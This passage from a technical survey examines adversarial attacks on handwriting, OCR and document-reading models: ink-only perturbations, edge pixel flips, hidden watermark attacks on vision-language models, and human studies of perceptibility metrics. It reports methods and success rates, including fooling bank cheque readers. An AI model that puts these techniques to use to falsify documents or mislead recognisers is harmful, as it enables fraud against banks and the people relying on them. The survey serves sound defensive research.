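Beerens and Higham recorded which wrong digit was easiest to reach for each of 1,000 images. For a 9, the unrestricted attack most often ended at 7 (42% of cases), while the ink-only attack ended at 4 in 63%. They explain that an open-topped 4 looks like a 9 without the top of its loop. Similarly, the ink-only attack turned a 3 into a 7 in 10% of cases, compared with 4% for the unrestricted attack, since a 7 needs less ink than a 3. Removing ink from a 1 doesn't produce any obvious digit, and the ink-only results for 1s were spread fairly evenly across the other digits.

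These patterns suggest that the attack works partly by fading the strokes that separate one digit from another. People can probably still read most of the altered digits correctly, because the network misclassifies them long before the stroke disappears. But if the attack fades the top of a 9 far enough, people will read a 4, and the ink rule allows this. Capping the percentage by which each pixel can fade would help. With ε = 0.2, every pixel of full ink keeps at least 80% of its darkness, which is easy to read on white paper.

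The rule also did not make the networks harder to attack. Beerens and Higham repeated the test on a convolutional network with 99% accuracy, compared with 97% for the simpler network. The unrestricted attack needed larger changes on the more accurate network, but the ink-only attack needed them only for the digits that were already hardest to alter.

They also ran the attacks without access to the network's gradients, by raising one pixel at a time by 0.001 and recording how the scores changed. The results were essentially the same. But 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, so this works only if the attacker can submit decimal pixel values and see the score for every digit. Ordinary image files don't store decimal pixel values, and most real services don't accept them or return every score.

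### The same rule with black ink stored as zero

Limiting each pixel's change to ε times its value protects blank paper only because MNIST stores paper as 0. If paper were stored as 1 and ink as 0, the limit would be ε for paper and 0 for ink, so an attacker could cover the paper in haze but could not change the strokes.

The table shows how much each kind of pixel can change, in grey levels, at ε = 0.1. The scan has paper at 230 and ink at 50, as in the earlier examples.

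| How the image stores brightness | Paper can change by | Ink can change by |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: paper 0, ink 255 | 0 | 25.5 |
| Paper 255, ink 0 | 25.5 | 0 |
| Scan: paper 230, ink 50 | 23 | 5 |
| Inverted scan: paper 25, ink 205 | 2.5 | 20.5 |

On an ordinary scan, the rule has the opposite of its intended effect. A change of 23 grey levels on blank paper appears as an obvious haze, but the norms of the change stay within the same limits as before, so checking them would not reveal the haze.

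Inverting the scan mostly fixes this. Real paper is seldom pure white, so it does not become exactly zero, and the attacker can still change it by 2.5 grey levels. To keep the paper exactly as it was, a researcher has to set it to zero first, as Hafemann and colleagues did with signatures, or choose a different f. Beerens and Higham's formula allows any f with no negative values, such as one that is 1 wherever the scan is darker than some threshold and 0 elsewhere. Setting that threshold means deciding where the ink ends, which is hard for faint pencil or stained paper. Beerens and Higham suggest using object recognition to find the background automatically, but leave it for later work.

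Beerens and Higham also leave tests on signatures, postcodes, dates, cheques and whole documents for later. When they attacked TrOCR the following year, they used scanned lines, where the ink rule would have been useful, but measured the changes only by L2. Their MNIST results are therefore the main evidence for the rule, and MNIST has the clean, zero-valued background that suits the rule best.

### Flipping pixels at the edge of a stroke

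Many systems binarise a page before they read it, and an attacker may have to supply a black-and-white image. The attacker can then change a pixel only by flipping it between 0 and 1. Any flip gives the change an L-infinity norm of 1, so a budget below 1 permits no change, while a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image.

With k flips, the L0 count and the L1 norm are both k, and the L2 norm is √k. The usual L2 budgets for MNIST, 1.5 and 2, would allow two and four flips, respectively.

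Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, therefore limit the number of flips directly. They set the limit according to the amount of writing in the image:

k = α · (number of ink pixels) / (number of characters)

with α = 1/5. The attacker may flip as many pixels as a fifth of the ink in an average character. For a binarised MNIST digit, with about 100 ink pixels, that is about 20 flips.

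Unlike limits on RMSE and relative L2 size, this limit doesn't allow a larger total change as a line gets longer. A line twice as long has about twice as much ink and twice as many characters, so k stays the same. The earlier line of 1,920 by 120 pixels is one-tenth ink. If it has 45 characters, each has 512 ink pixels on average, and the attacker may flip 102 pixels in the whole line. That rules out adding the full crossbar that turns an "l" into a "t", which takes 180 pixels. It still allows a decimal point of 36 pixels, because the attacker can make all the flips in one place.

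A limit of a fifth of the ink is also generous for single digits. In the human study by Tramèr and colleagues, a change of 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, and the successful changes averaged about 26 pixels. The limit is therefore close to the amount that changes a digit's meaning, and an attacker who uses all of it could sometimes produce an ordinary forgery.

In practice the attacks needed much less than the limit allowed. The simplest version of Balkanski and colleagues' program tries flipping each pixel in turn and keeps the flip that most reduces the network's confidence in the right answer. It repeats this until the answer changes or it reaches the limit. They ran it on 100 MNIST digits that a network with 99% accuracy had classified correctly. For 80% of them, it needed to flip at most 7 of the 784 pixels, about 7% of the ink in an average digit. People would very probably still read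 the same digit after so few flips.

Readers would notice a black pixel in the middle of blank paper, though, or a white one in the middle of a stroke, because it contrasts with everything around it. Balkanski and colleagues therefore added a rule that the attack may flip only pixels on the boundary between black and white. A pixel qualifies if at least one of its eight neighbours is the opposite colour. The stroke then looks slightly rough instead of having specks beside it.

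The boundary rule raised the number of flips only slightly, since the success rate at each count stayed close to that of the simpler program. They judged the result far less noticeable. If they are right, the L0 count ranks the two kinds of change in the wrong order, for the same reason L2 did with the ink-only attack.

Limiting flips to stroke edges is also meant to keep changes unsuspicious, since binarised handwriting already has ragged edges. A few such flips may even be undetectable on a large image, but they are detectable on a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, where each pixel is a large part of the stroke. Balkanski and colleagues judged the images themselves and did not test them with readers.

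The boundary rule alone does not preserve the meaning. The program recomputes the boundary after each flip, so a new black pixel makes the white pixels next to it eligible. An attacker can extend a stroke one pixel at a time until it closes the gap at the top of a 4. Only the limit on the number of flipped pixels prevents this. That limit also forbids some harmless changes, such as shifting a 3 sideways by one pixel, which flips at least 40 pixels, all of them on the boundary.

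When the attacker supplies a grey scan and the system binarises it, small changes flip pixels almost only on the blurred edges of strokes, where values lie close to the threshold. A small L-infinity budget before binarisation therefore has much the same effect as the boundary rule after it, even though the budget sets the same limit for every pixel.

Balkanski and colleagues found the same weakness in more realistic systems. They trained a recogniser on handwritten amounts of two to eight digits from a Uruguayan bank's cheques, and fooled it by flipping only a few pixels. An older method, which picks pixels at random and flips them whenever this helps, succeeded less than 20% of the time because it spread its flips over all the digits instead of concentrating on one. Tesseract, which reads printed text, misread about half of 100 four-letter words as a different English word after a single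 pixel flip. They also got commercial cheque-reading software used by US banks to misread the amount in digits and the amount in words as the same wrong sum on 19 of 111 cheques.

They also proved that no attack can promise to succeed within a fixed number of flips. For black-and-white images with n pixels and m possible answers, there is a simple linear classifier for which every answer has at least one image that withstands

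n/4 − √(2n · ln m) / 2

flips. For images the size of an MNIST digit and ten answers, that is about 166. The proof does not concern handwriting, since it chooses the classifier's weights at random. For real digits such resistance would be a fault, because 166 flips are enough to erase an average digit completely and draw most of another.

In the same year, Chen and Xu (2020) used a greyscale version of the edge limit in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*. Their attack could change only the printed characters and a border one pixel wide around them, by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered text looked bolder, as it might after a fault in printing or scanning. The attack made a recogniser for printed Chinese output the chosen wrong text for 87.3% of lines, only slightly below the 92.4% it reached when it could change the whole image.

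### Hiding the change in a watermark

Chen and Xu's main proposal was to put the changes inside a watermark. Text usually sits on a clean page, where the haze left by an ordinary attack would make readers suspicious. But documents often carry a pale word or logo across the page, and readers are used to ignoring it.

In terms of Beerens and Higham's rule, f is 1 inside the watermark and 0 elsewhere. Chen and Xu set ε to 0.2, so each pixel in the watermark can change by up to 51 grey levels. The change is meant to be visible. The attack aims to meet both the unsuspicious and meaning-preserving conditions, so human readers must take the change for an ordinary watermark and still be able to read the text.

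Chen and Xu made 158 lines of printed Chinese and tried to change one character in each to a similar-looking one with an opposite meaning. All the attacks had a budget of 0.2.

| What the attack could change | Gave the chosen text | Gave any wrong text |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| Characters and a one-pixel border | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| A watermark shape | 60.8% | 61.4% |
| A watermark shape, darkening only | 52.5% | 53.2% |
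| A watermark shape, with a plain watermark already there | 55.1% | 71.5% |
| Nothing (a plain watermark alone) | – | 37.9% |

The third row did not look much like a watermark, because the attack changed only some of the pixels in the shape and left gaps. Starting from a complete plain watermark made it look more real. Restricting the attack to darkening pixels also helped, since white paper cannot get any lighter and lightening pixels only fades the text. Each change reduced the share of lines that were read as the chosen text.

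The last row matters most for judging such attacks, because a plain watermark with no attack made the recogniser misread more than a third of the lines. An attack that aims only for a wrong reading should therefore be judged only by how much it adds to that figure. Chen and Xu placed every watermark in the centre of the line, which they suggest is one reason for the lower success rates.

In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) used a program to choose where to place the watermark. The program first runs an unrestricted attack and finds the largest area that it changes. It then places the watermark over that area and repeats the attack inside it. On printed English in five fonts, this produced the chosen wrong text every time, whether they changed one letter or replaced a whole word. When they moved the watermark about ten pixels to the right of the letter, the success rate fell to between 36%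 and 45% for four of the fonts.

The watermark also made the attack easier in one respect. Black letters contrast less with grey paper than with white, so a smaller change is enough to alter how the recogniser reads a letter. In one example, replacing a letter of the word "parts" required an RMSE of 7.5 grey levels on white paper and 5.0 inside a watermark. These figures leave out the watermark, which darkens white paper by 81 grey levels wherever it falls. Measured from the clean page, the watermarked image has changed far more than the hazy one, so judged by a norm, it would count as the more visible attack.

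Chen and colleagues also compared norms for the attack without a watermark. For text in Arial, limiting the L-infinity norm gave an RMSE of 13 grey levels and severe background noise. Limiting L2 gave an RMSE of 5.5 and a cleaner picture, because the attack could change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest unchanged, so they used L2 from then on. The choice of norm makes a visible difference on a white page, but clearing the background required the watermark.

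Neither study tested whether readers find the watermarks natural or can still read the text underneath. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that grey watermarks sometimes make text harder to read. They suggest keeping the watermark off the letters or using a coloured one, which the recogniser converts to the required shade of grey before reading the text.

### A watermark that readers have tested

Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, applied the idea to attack newer models that take in a whole document page and answer questions about it or convert it to text. They also asked people to look at the pages. Their watermark repeats the word "confidential" diagonally in small type and covers about 8% of the page. The attack can change only the pixels in those letters.

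The attack changes the watermark so that the model's internal description of the page, the lists of numbers it calculates from the image, differs as much as possible from its description of the clean page. It does not aim for a particular wrong answer. The attacker needs access to the part of the model that processes images but does not need to know what anyone will ask.

Han and colleagues used 1,285 document pages with 5,349 questions. They counted how often the model gave a wrong, irrelevant or missing answer to a question it had answered correctly on the clean page. As a control, they added random noise of about the same strength to the same letters.

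| Page | Qwen2.5-VL fails | InternVL2.5 fails | Readers who found all the text readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | 99.2% |
| Plain watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% | 98.4% |
| Watermark with random noise | 5.2% | 8.3% | Not tested |
| Watermark altered to attack the model | 96.8% | 71.9% | 97.9% and 97.6% |

In the controls, a plain watermark and a noisy one did little harm, so most of the damage comes from how the attack arranges the changes, not simply from the watermark covering the text. When Han and colleagues moved the watermark almost entirely onto blank areas of the page, Qwen2.5-VL still failed on 99% of the questions. InternVL2.5 failed on only 22%, compared with 64% when the watermark lay mostly on text. They suspect this is because InternVL2.5 processes the page in separate tiles.

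In the reading test, 15 volunteers each looked at 200 pages, seeing one version of each page without knowing which. They could zoom in and take as long as they liked. They judged whether they could clearly read all of the original text, numbers and symbols on each page. Compared with a plain watermark, the attack lowered the share of positive answers by less than one percentage point, or four to six answers out of 750.

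This is good evidence that the pages stay readable but weaker evidence that they keep their meaning, because the volunteers did not write down what they read. A person who doesn't see a faded decimal point will still report that everything is readable, but a transcription would have shown that the point was missed.

About 94–95% of the volunteers could read the watermark, but the test did not measure whether it looked odd to them. The attack can make it look quite odd. Black letters at 30% opacity on white paper are at about grey level 178. The limit of 0.5 lets the attack take any of those pixels down to 51, as dark as ink, or up to white. A penalty for large changes kept most of them smaller, but in a sample of 200 pages the changes within the letters still had an RMSE of 31 grey levels for Qwen2.5-VL and 51 for InternVL2.5. An ordinary watermark has an even tone, so a mottled one might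 make a careful reader suspicious.

Such limits can differ greatly from a norm budget. Watermark and attack together had an RMSE of roughly 17 to 20 grey levels from the clean page, measured over the whole page, which is more than twenty times the 0.7 that Beerens and Higham needed for targeted attacks on TrOCR. Judging by the norm alone, one would expect these pages to be much harder for people to read.

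### What carries over to handwriting

None of the three watermark studies reports results for handwriting separately. The argument for using a watermark applies to handwriting as well as print, since a handwritten page is also mostly blank and a haze shows up just as clearly. Guo and colleagues found that the usual attacks for getting a forged signature accepted failed because of the clean background.

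A plain watermark may cause more reading errors in handwriting than in print. Chen and colleagues' recogniser read all their clean images correctly, but with a plain watermark it read only 6.6% of the images in Courier, the thinnest font, and between 53% and 77% in the others. Most of the errors in Courier were lost letters. A fine pen also makes thin strokes, and a recogniser that wasn't trained on watermarked handwriting might fail without any attack. Any study of watermark attacks on handwriting would need the plain-watermark control that Han and colleagues used.

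Systems that clean the image first are harder to attack with a watermark. Chen and colleagues' watermark has a grey level of 174, and the attack can darken its pixels as far as 123. A system that binarises at 128 would turn almost the whole watermark white and remove most of the attack, leaving black specks only where pixels were darkened by nearly the full budget. Han and colleagues' larger limit would leave more specks, but the result would look like broken lettering, not a watermark.

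A watermark is harder to remove once it has mixed with the text. Chen and Xu tried a standard method that fills in the marked area from the surrounding pixels. After this, the attack never produced its chosen text, but the recogniser misread every line because the method had also removed parts of the characters. The method would probably work no better on joined handwriting, since a gap in a stroke can split one letter into two.

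Small marks are a particular risk. Where a watermark letter crosses the writing, Han and colleagues' rule lets the attacker lighten black ink to mid-grey as well as darken the paper. This may fade part of a printed letter that readers can infer from the rest of the word, but in a handwritten sum it could fade a decimal point or the crossbar of a 7. The area limit of 8% of the page does not prevent this, because it is thousands of times larger than a decimal point.

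The watermark also has to suit the document. People expect one on a company report or a draft contract but not on a personal letter or a signature card. Handwritten documents have other marks that readers tend to ignore, such as ruled lines, stamps and the printed patterns on cheques. Chen and Xu mention the official stamps on documents in Asian countries as a similar case but did not test them.

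Finally, the attack is weaker if the page is resized before it reaches the model. When Han and colleagues shrank the pages so that the longer side was at most 1,280 pixels, Qwen2.5-VL's failure rate fell from 98% of the questions to 17%, compared with 9% for a plain watermark. InternVL2.5 still failed on 49%. Designing the watermark for several sizes at once raised these figures to 33% and 64%. Handwriting recognisers resize almost every image they receive, so an attacker would need to know how they do it. The test did not include printing and scanning the page.

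## Do norms track what people see? Human tests and other distances

Researchers who confine an attack to the ink or to a watermark do so partly because they think a change with a smaller norm can be easier to see on a page than one with a larger norm. They mostly judged this by eye. A few experiments have tested norms directly against human vision, but nearly all used photographs, and the only handwriting they included was MNIST digits.

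### Strengthening a change until people notice it

If a norm matched human vision, the smallest noticeable change to an image would have the same norm whatever form the change took. Sen, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. People looked at the original, pressed an arrow key to strengthen one kind of change step by step, and stopped when they first saw a difference. They could step back to the original at any time.

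The researchers applied ten kinds of change to each photograph. Eight moved a chosen set of colour values by the same amount towards the middle of the scale. The other two followed the noise patterns that FGSM and PGD produce. The researchers recruited 68 people online and added four trials in which the picture changed abruptly at step 20. They kept only the 42 who stopped within two steps of that point in all four.

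| Photograph | Norm, in grey levels | Kind of change | Median size when people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | L1 | FGSM noise | 1,068,581 |
| Panda | L1 | 96 random pixels | 8,928 |
| Macaw | L2 | PGD noise | 1,049 |
| Macaw | L2 | Every colour value, equally | 4,402 |
| Cat | L-infinity | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | L-infinity | Square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 |

The two L2 figures for the macaw are easier to compare as averages over the picture's 268,203 colour values. People noticed PGD noise at an RMSE of about 2 grey levels, but they noticed an even change only at 8.5. An L2 budget set just low enough to keep the noise invisible would therefore rule out many even changes that nobody sees.

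L1, L2 and L-infinity belong to a family of norms with the general form

Lp = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and another value of p might have fitted better. Sen and colleagues found a way to test them all together. If a change moves s values by the amount a each, its norm is a · s^(1/p). Two changes that move the same number of values should then become noticeable at the same a, for any p. On the cat, people noticed a change to 288 randomly scattered red values at 62 grey levels, but a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. No value of p can explain that difference.

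In the panda image, people noticed a change to a central square once it reached 6 grey levels, but noticed the same change to the whole picture only at 9.5, although the whole-picture change has the larger norm for every finite p. Sen and colleagues suspect that the border of the square stood out against the black and white fur. A border would probably show up at least as well on blank paper, so confining a haze to a box around one word may make the haze easier to see.

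Of the norms and other measures tested, the norm with p = 3 fitted best, but it still varied a lot from one kind of change to another. The experiment is a limited guide to real attacks because it used only three photographs and people always started from the original, which a bank clerk seldom has. We can also infer little about blank paper from a threshold of 2 grey levels on a macaw's feathers, because blank paper has no texture to mask noise.

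### A stroke that moves by one pixel

The case of thin dark strokes can be worked out with arithmetic. The earlier patch is 100 by 100 pixels, with paper at grey level 230 and an upright stroke at grey level 50 that is 6 pixels wide and 40 tall. The table compares three changes to this patch, in grey levels.

| Change | L1 | L2 | L3 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze of 8 grey levels on every pixel | 80,000 | 800 | 172 | 8 |
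| Stroke moved sideways by one pixel | 14,400 | 1,610 | 776 | 180 |
| New decimal point of 6 by 6 pixels | 6,480 | 1,080 | 594 | 180 |

Few readers would notice the moved stroke on paper, while the decimal point could divide a sum of money by ten. Both change pixels by 180 grey levels, but the moved stroke changes 80 pixels and the decimal point only 36, so no norm in the family can rank the decimal point as the larger change. L1 ranks both below the haze. It would rank the decimal point, which adds up to 6,480, below even a haze of a single grey level, which adds up to 10,000.

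The problem gets worse as strokes get thinner. Moving a stroke sideways by one pixel changes two pixels in each row, however wide the stroke is. Erasing it changes as many pixels in each row as the stroke is wide. A thin line in an MNIST digit is about two pixels wide, and at a width of two pixels, moving the stroke by one pixel and erasing it have the same L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

Borji illustrates the same point with shifts, rotations and distortions of an MNIST digit. The point holds for photographs too. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two small photographs that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly to fool a network. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and the L2 norm of the change was at least 15.8, about 30 times the usual budget of 0.5 for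 such pictures.

Training within a norm budget doesn't prepare a network for changes the budget leaves out. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained to resist L-infinity changes still fail on small rotations and shifts.

### Small norms that change the picture

In Sharif and colleagues' terms, the shift shows that a small norm is not necessary for two images to look alike. They tested whether it is sufficient in three online studies with a total of 399 people. Each person labelled 25 images from one of three groups: unaltered images, images altered to fool only a network, and images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The network was one that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack.

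| Images | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | L0, about 35 to 38 pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | L-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last three columns give the share of labels that were correct. For the digits, a member of the team edited 75 images by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. People rated their confidence in the wrong digits they saw at 4.19 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.47 for the unaltered digits. The later relabelling study by Tramèr and colleagues found the same effect, but the hand edits here changed somewhat more pixels and succeeded much more often.

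The results for photographs are weaker evidence against the usual budgets because the limits tested were much larger. An L2 norm of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR10 budget, and an L∞ norm of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels, about three times the usual 8. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 limit because they found no accepted one. They also stress that their images show what a budget permits. Attacks that target only a network may still produce images that people read correctly, as the 97% result for digits suggests.

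That 97% is for an attack from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which sets chosen pixels of a digit to full ink, two at a time, and needed 32 pixels on average. The paper concludes that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation" because people still classified the digits correctly when the attack had changed fewer than 112 of the 784 pixels (14.29%). Correct classification is evidence that the change preserves the digit's meaning, but 32 pixels of full ink on a 28 by 28 image are plainly visible.

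People can even tell which wrong digit the added pixels are meant to produce. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports an experiment in which 200 people saw 100 digits altered by this kind of attack and tried to pick the network's wrong answer from ten ordinary digits shown alongside. Of the participants, 89% did better than chance, and for 73% of the images, their choices matched the network's more often than chance. So an image of this kind can stay readable as the original digit and still carry visible traces of another.

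### One budget, several degrees of visibility

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks that all had an L-infinity budget of 16 grey levels. Ten people each looked at 40 altered images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They didn't know that all 40 were altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half, the percentages show only which attacks look worse than others.

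In a separate test, half of the 50 images were untouched. People flagged 42% of the images altered by the newest attack at 16 grey levels, and 27.4% at 8. The researchers conclude that most altered images go unnoticed. But people also misjudged more of the untouched images in the 8-level test, so the detection rates can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rates.

Conversely, people sometimes hardly mind changes with large norms. In the user study for *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people chose between an original and an altered image, so a score of 0.5 means no preference. When the researchers relaxed the L-infinity limit of an ordinary noise attack to about 0.34, its score fell from 0.497 to 0.332. Their own attacks, which edit a picture's content instead of adding noise, reached similar norms with small drops that were not statistically significant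 (0.476 to 0.437 for one, 0.433 to 0.406 for the other).

The ballot study by Kamal and colleagues is a rough version of Sen's test with ink on paper. The six election security experts also voted on other norms. They accepted an L1 attack with a norm of 20, but for the L0 attack they accepted one changed pixel and rejected ten. Ten changed pixels have an L1 norm of at most 10, so the experts rejected dots with at most half the L1 norm of a change they had accepted. The sizes tested were far apart and the panel was small, but the result fits what one would expect on blank paper, where isolated dark dots stand out.

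### Tests on text and documents

None of these studies asked readers whether they could detect an adversarial change in a line of handwriting or a signature. The nearest evidence comes from printed and typed text and is mostly about reading. Han and colleagues asked volunteers whether document pages were readable, not whether anything looked altered. For *AIRRI*, researchers showed altered text to four experts in typography, design and cognitive psychology. In the interviews, three things mattered for readability: keeping the letters' structure, letting the eye follow the line, and having enough contrast between text and background. Moving a stroke by one pixel preserves all three, whatever the norm of the change.

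*FontCode* (2017), a method for hiding data in printed documents by slightly changing the shapes of letters, comes closest to testing visibility. Raters saw a paragraph in Times New Roman and two other paragraphs, and chose which of the two had a font closer to Times New Roman. This forced choice is about the shape of strokes, so the same design would suit handwriting.

In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) studied typed text in which lookalike characters replace letters, such as "εrgo" for "ergo". They collected people's judgements of whether such strings were legible and trained models to predict them. The best models reached an F1 score of 0.91 (1 would be perfect) and picked the more legible of two strings 86% of the time. Researchers could collect similar judgements for altered handwriting, although they would probably need many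 more examples because letters are joined and handwriting varies.

### Structural similarity

Other distances might do better than norms. The oldest common one is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which engineers designed to measure how much compression harms a picture. It compares small windows of two images x and y using their means μ, their standard deviations σ and their covariance σxy:

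SSIM = (2μxμy + C₁)/(μx² + μy² + C₁) × (2σxσy + C₂)/(σx² + σy² + C₂) × (σxy + C₃)/(σxσy + C₃)

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the result stable when the other terms are near zero. A score of 1 means that the windows are identical. Here are the scores for some changes to handwriting, with windows of 7 by 7 pixels and the usual constants (6.5, 58.5 and 29.3 for grey levels):

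| Change | SSIM in the window |
|---|---|
| Haze of 8 grey levels on blank paper at 230 | 0.48 |
| The same haze across the edge of a stroke | 0.996 |
| Stroke two pixels wide, moved by one pixel | 0.30 |
| Blank paper at 230, darkened evenly by 8 | 0.999 |
| Blank paper stored as 0, raised evenly by 8 | 0.09 |

The first two rows look promising because the stroke's contrast outweighs the haze near it, as in human visual masking, while the same haze on blank paper gets a large penalty. But the window also covers plain paper up to three pixels from the stroke, where people could still see the haze.

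The third row shows SSIM failing as norms do, since it scores the moved stroke worse than the haze. The last two rows show the same visible change under different polarity. SSIM compares means as a ratio, so a change of 8 affects the score far more on a background of 0 than on one of 230. The same SSIM limit would therefore allow quite different changes to MNIST and to an ordinary scan.

Sharif and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that SSIM can separate more readable pictures from less readable ones when L2 cannot. They made two groups of altered photographs, both with an L2 norm of 6, starting one from an image with high SSIM and the other from an image with low SSIM. People correctly labelled 89% of the high-SSIM group and 57% of the low-SSIM group.

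They also found cases where SSIM fails. A slightly rotated photograph of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original. Two portraits with different faces scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 between one of those portraits and a copy with noise added. In Sen and colleagues' data, the SSIM at which people noticed a change also varied with the kind of change.

### Distances learned from photographs

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two images through a neural network trained on photographs and compares the network's internal values. Its designers weighted the differences to match people's judgements of which photographs look more alike. A lower score means a smaller difference.

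Some researchers use the score to set a visibility limit. According to *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025), which tests a way of detecting altered photographs, two images are generally similar below a score of 0.2, and people can see a significant difference above 0.3. *RAID* reports average scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for altered images with L-infinity budgets of 8, 16 and 32 grey levels, but warns that a low score shows only that measured distortion is low, not that people would miss the change.

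*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for an attack with a budget of 8 grey levels, 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize, and 0.006 for nearly lossless JPEG compression. LPIPS therefore puts the attack and a small geometric change at about the same distance. That may be fair for a photograph, but on handwriting a two-pixel shift can be invisible while the attack's noise is an obvious haze.

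Learned distances may also suit handwriting poorly because their networks were trained on pictures full of texture, and handwriting has almost none. The score may also depend on how an MNIST digit is enlarged and copied into three colour channels so that the network can use it.

The other reason applies to any distance that relies on a network. Sen and colleagues compared images by the last hidden layer of a network that classifies photographs. On the macaw, the median distance at which people noticed a change was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD noise. The PGD attack was designed to change that network's internal values, so the distance overstates how visible the noise is. An attacker who knows which network is used could also search for visible changes that produce only a small distance.

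### Moving ink instead of changing pixels

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, measures how much work it takes to rearrange one image into another, as if it were a pile of material. Work is the amount moved multiplied by the distance it travels. The version that Sen and colleagues tested, which also failed their test, compares only how many pixels have each brightness and ignores where they are. It would be useless for handwriting, because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9 with exactly the same pixel values.

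A version that counts distance across the page suits strokes much better. In its basic form, both images must contain the same amount of ink, so an attacker can move ink but not add any. In the patch above, darkening all the blank paper by 8 grey levels would take 78,080 grey levels of ink in total, but the stroke contains only 43,200, so the haze is impossible. Moving the whole stroke by one pixel is allowed and counts as one pixel of travel for each unit of ink.

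However, small edits with a large effect require even less work than a harmless shift. Moving an average MNIST digit by one pixel takes about 102 units of work, one for each full pixel of ink. Closing the gap at the top of a 4 might mean moving 4 pixels of ink from a stroke two pixels away, which takes 8 units. A budget large enough for the shift also allows a dozen such edits.

Under a limit on spatial warping, each pixel of the new image takes its value from a point in the old image no further away than the limit. Blank paper further than that from any stroke must stay blank, which rules out haze and stray dots. Moving the whole line by one pixel correctly counts as a warp of one pixel.

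But warping can bend strokes. At 300 dots per inch, a gap of half a millimetre is six pixels wide, so its two sides can meet even when no point may move more than three pixels. Neighbouring points can also move in opposite directions, which causes the same jitter as in Tamura and colleagues' pen movements. Programs that use warping therefore also need to limit how sharply the movement varies from pixel to pixel. This prevents jitter but still allows a smooth bend that closes a loop.

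Sharif and colleagues point out that combining limits doesn't automatically solve the problem. If an image must satisfy both a norm limit and a warping limit, the norm limit still excludes harmless shifts. If satisfying either limit is enough, the attacker can choose whichever one lets the reading change.

### People choosing during the search

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) replaces the distance measure with human judgment in an evolutionary search. A program generates a batch of altered images and blacks out those that the network still classifies correctly. A person picks the ones that look most like the original, and the program generates the next batch around those. The search needs only these choices, so nobody has to score similarity numerically. One set-up used 180 rounds, and in each round a person picked two images out of at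 most four.

To check that the result didn't depend on who was choosing, they asked 20 people to pick the five closest images from sets of up to 20 altered traffic signs and small photographs. Each person's choice differed from the group's average by 0.73 images, while the five images with the smallest L1 norms differed from it by 1.18. People therefore matched the group's average better than L1 did, though L1 did not do badly.

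They also attacked MNIST networks trained to resist L-infinity changes, with a larger batch and three rounds. They counted an image as a success if people could still read the digit correctly.

| L-infinity budget in training | FGSM at that budget | Search with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 46.7% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 46.7% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 73.3% |
| 0.15 | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| 0.2 | 36.7% | 83.3% |

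The comparison favours the search, because the search had no size limit and FGSM is a weak attack. It shows that the networks misread many digits that people still read correctly, but not that those digits look unaltered.

The method is appealing for handwriting because a person would reject a haze on blank paper and accept a line that has moved slightly, without needing a written rule. But a person can do this for only a few images at a time. The result also shows only which candidate looks closest, and that candidate may still not look close enough.

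### Why a perfect distance is as hard as reading

Each of these distances fails in some cases. A distance without such failures would be aligned, meaning that it puts every image closer to those that people read the same way than to any other. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

The proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest stored one. Suppose somebody has an aligned distance for digits:

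1. Store one example of each digit, ten images in all.
2. Measure the distance from a new image to each of the ten.
3. Answer with the label of the closest.

If the new image is a 7, the definition of alignment requires the stored 7 to be closer to it than the other nine stored digits, so choosing the label of the closest stored digit always gives the right answer. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance that is 0 when the classifier gives two images the same label and 1 when it doesn't.

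Real distances fall far short of this. The nearest-image classifier that Schott and colleagues tested needed a large collection of stored examples rather than ten, and it still misread some unaltered digits.

The lemma concerns what people read, not what they see, and the distance in the second half of the proof doesn't measure visibility. Alignment is also a demanding condition, since it requires a slanted 1 to be closer to every other 1 ever written than to any 7. Testing a recogniser requires a distance that works for small changes around each image. The lemma doesn't rule out such a distance, but the shift and the decimal point show that pixel norms don't provide one.

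### The case for keeping norms

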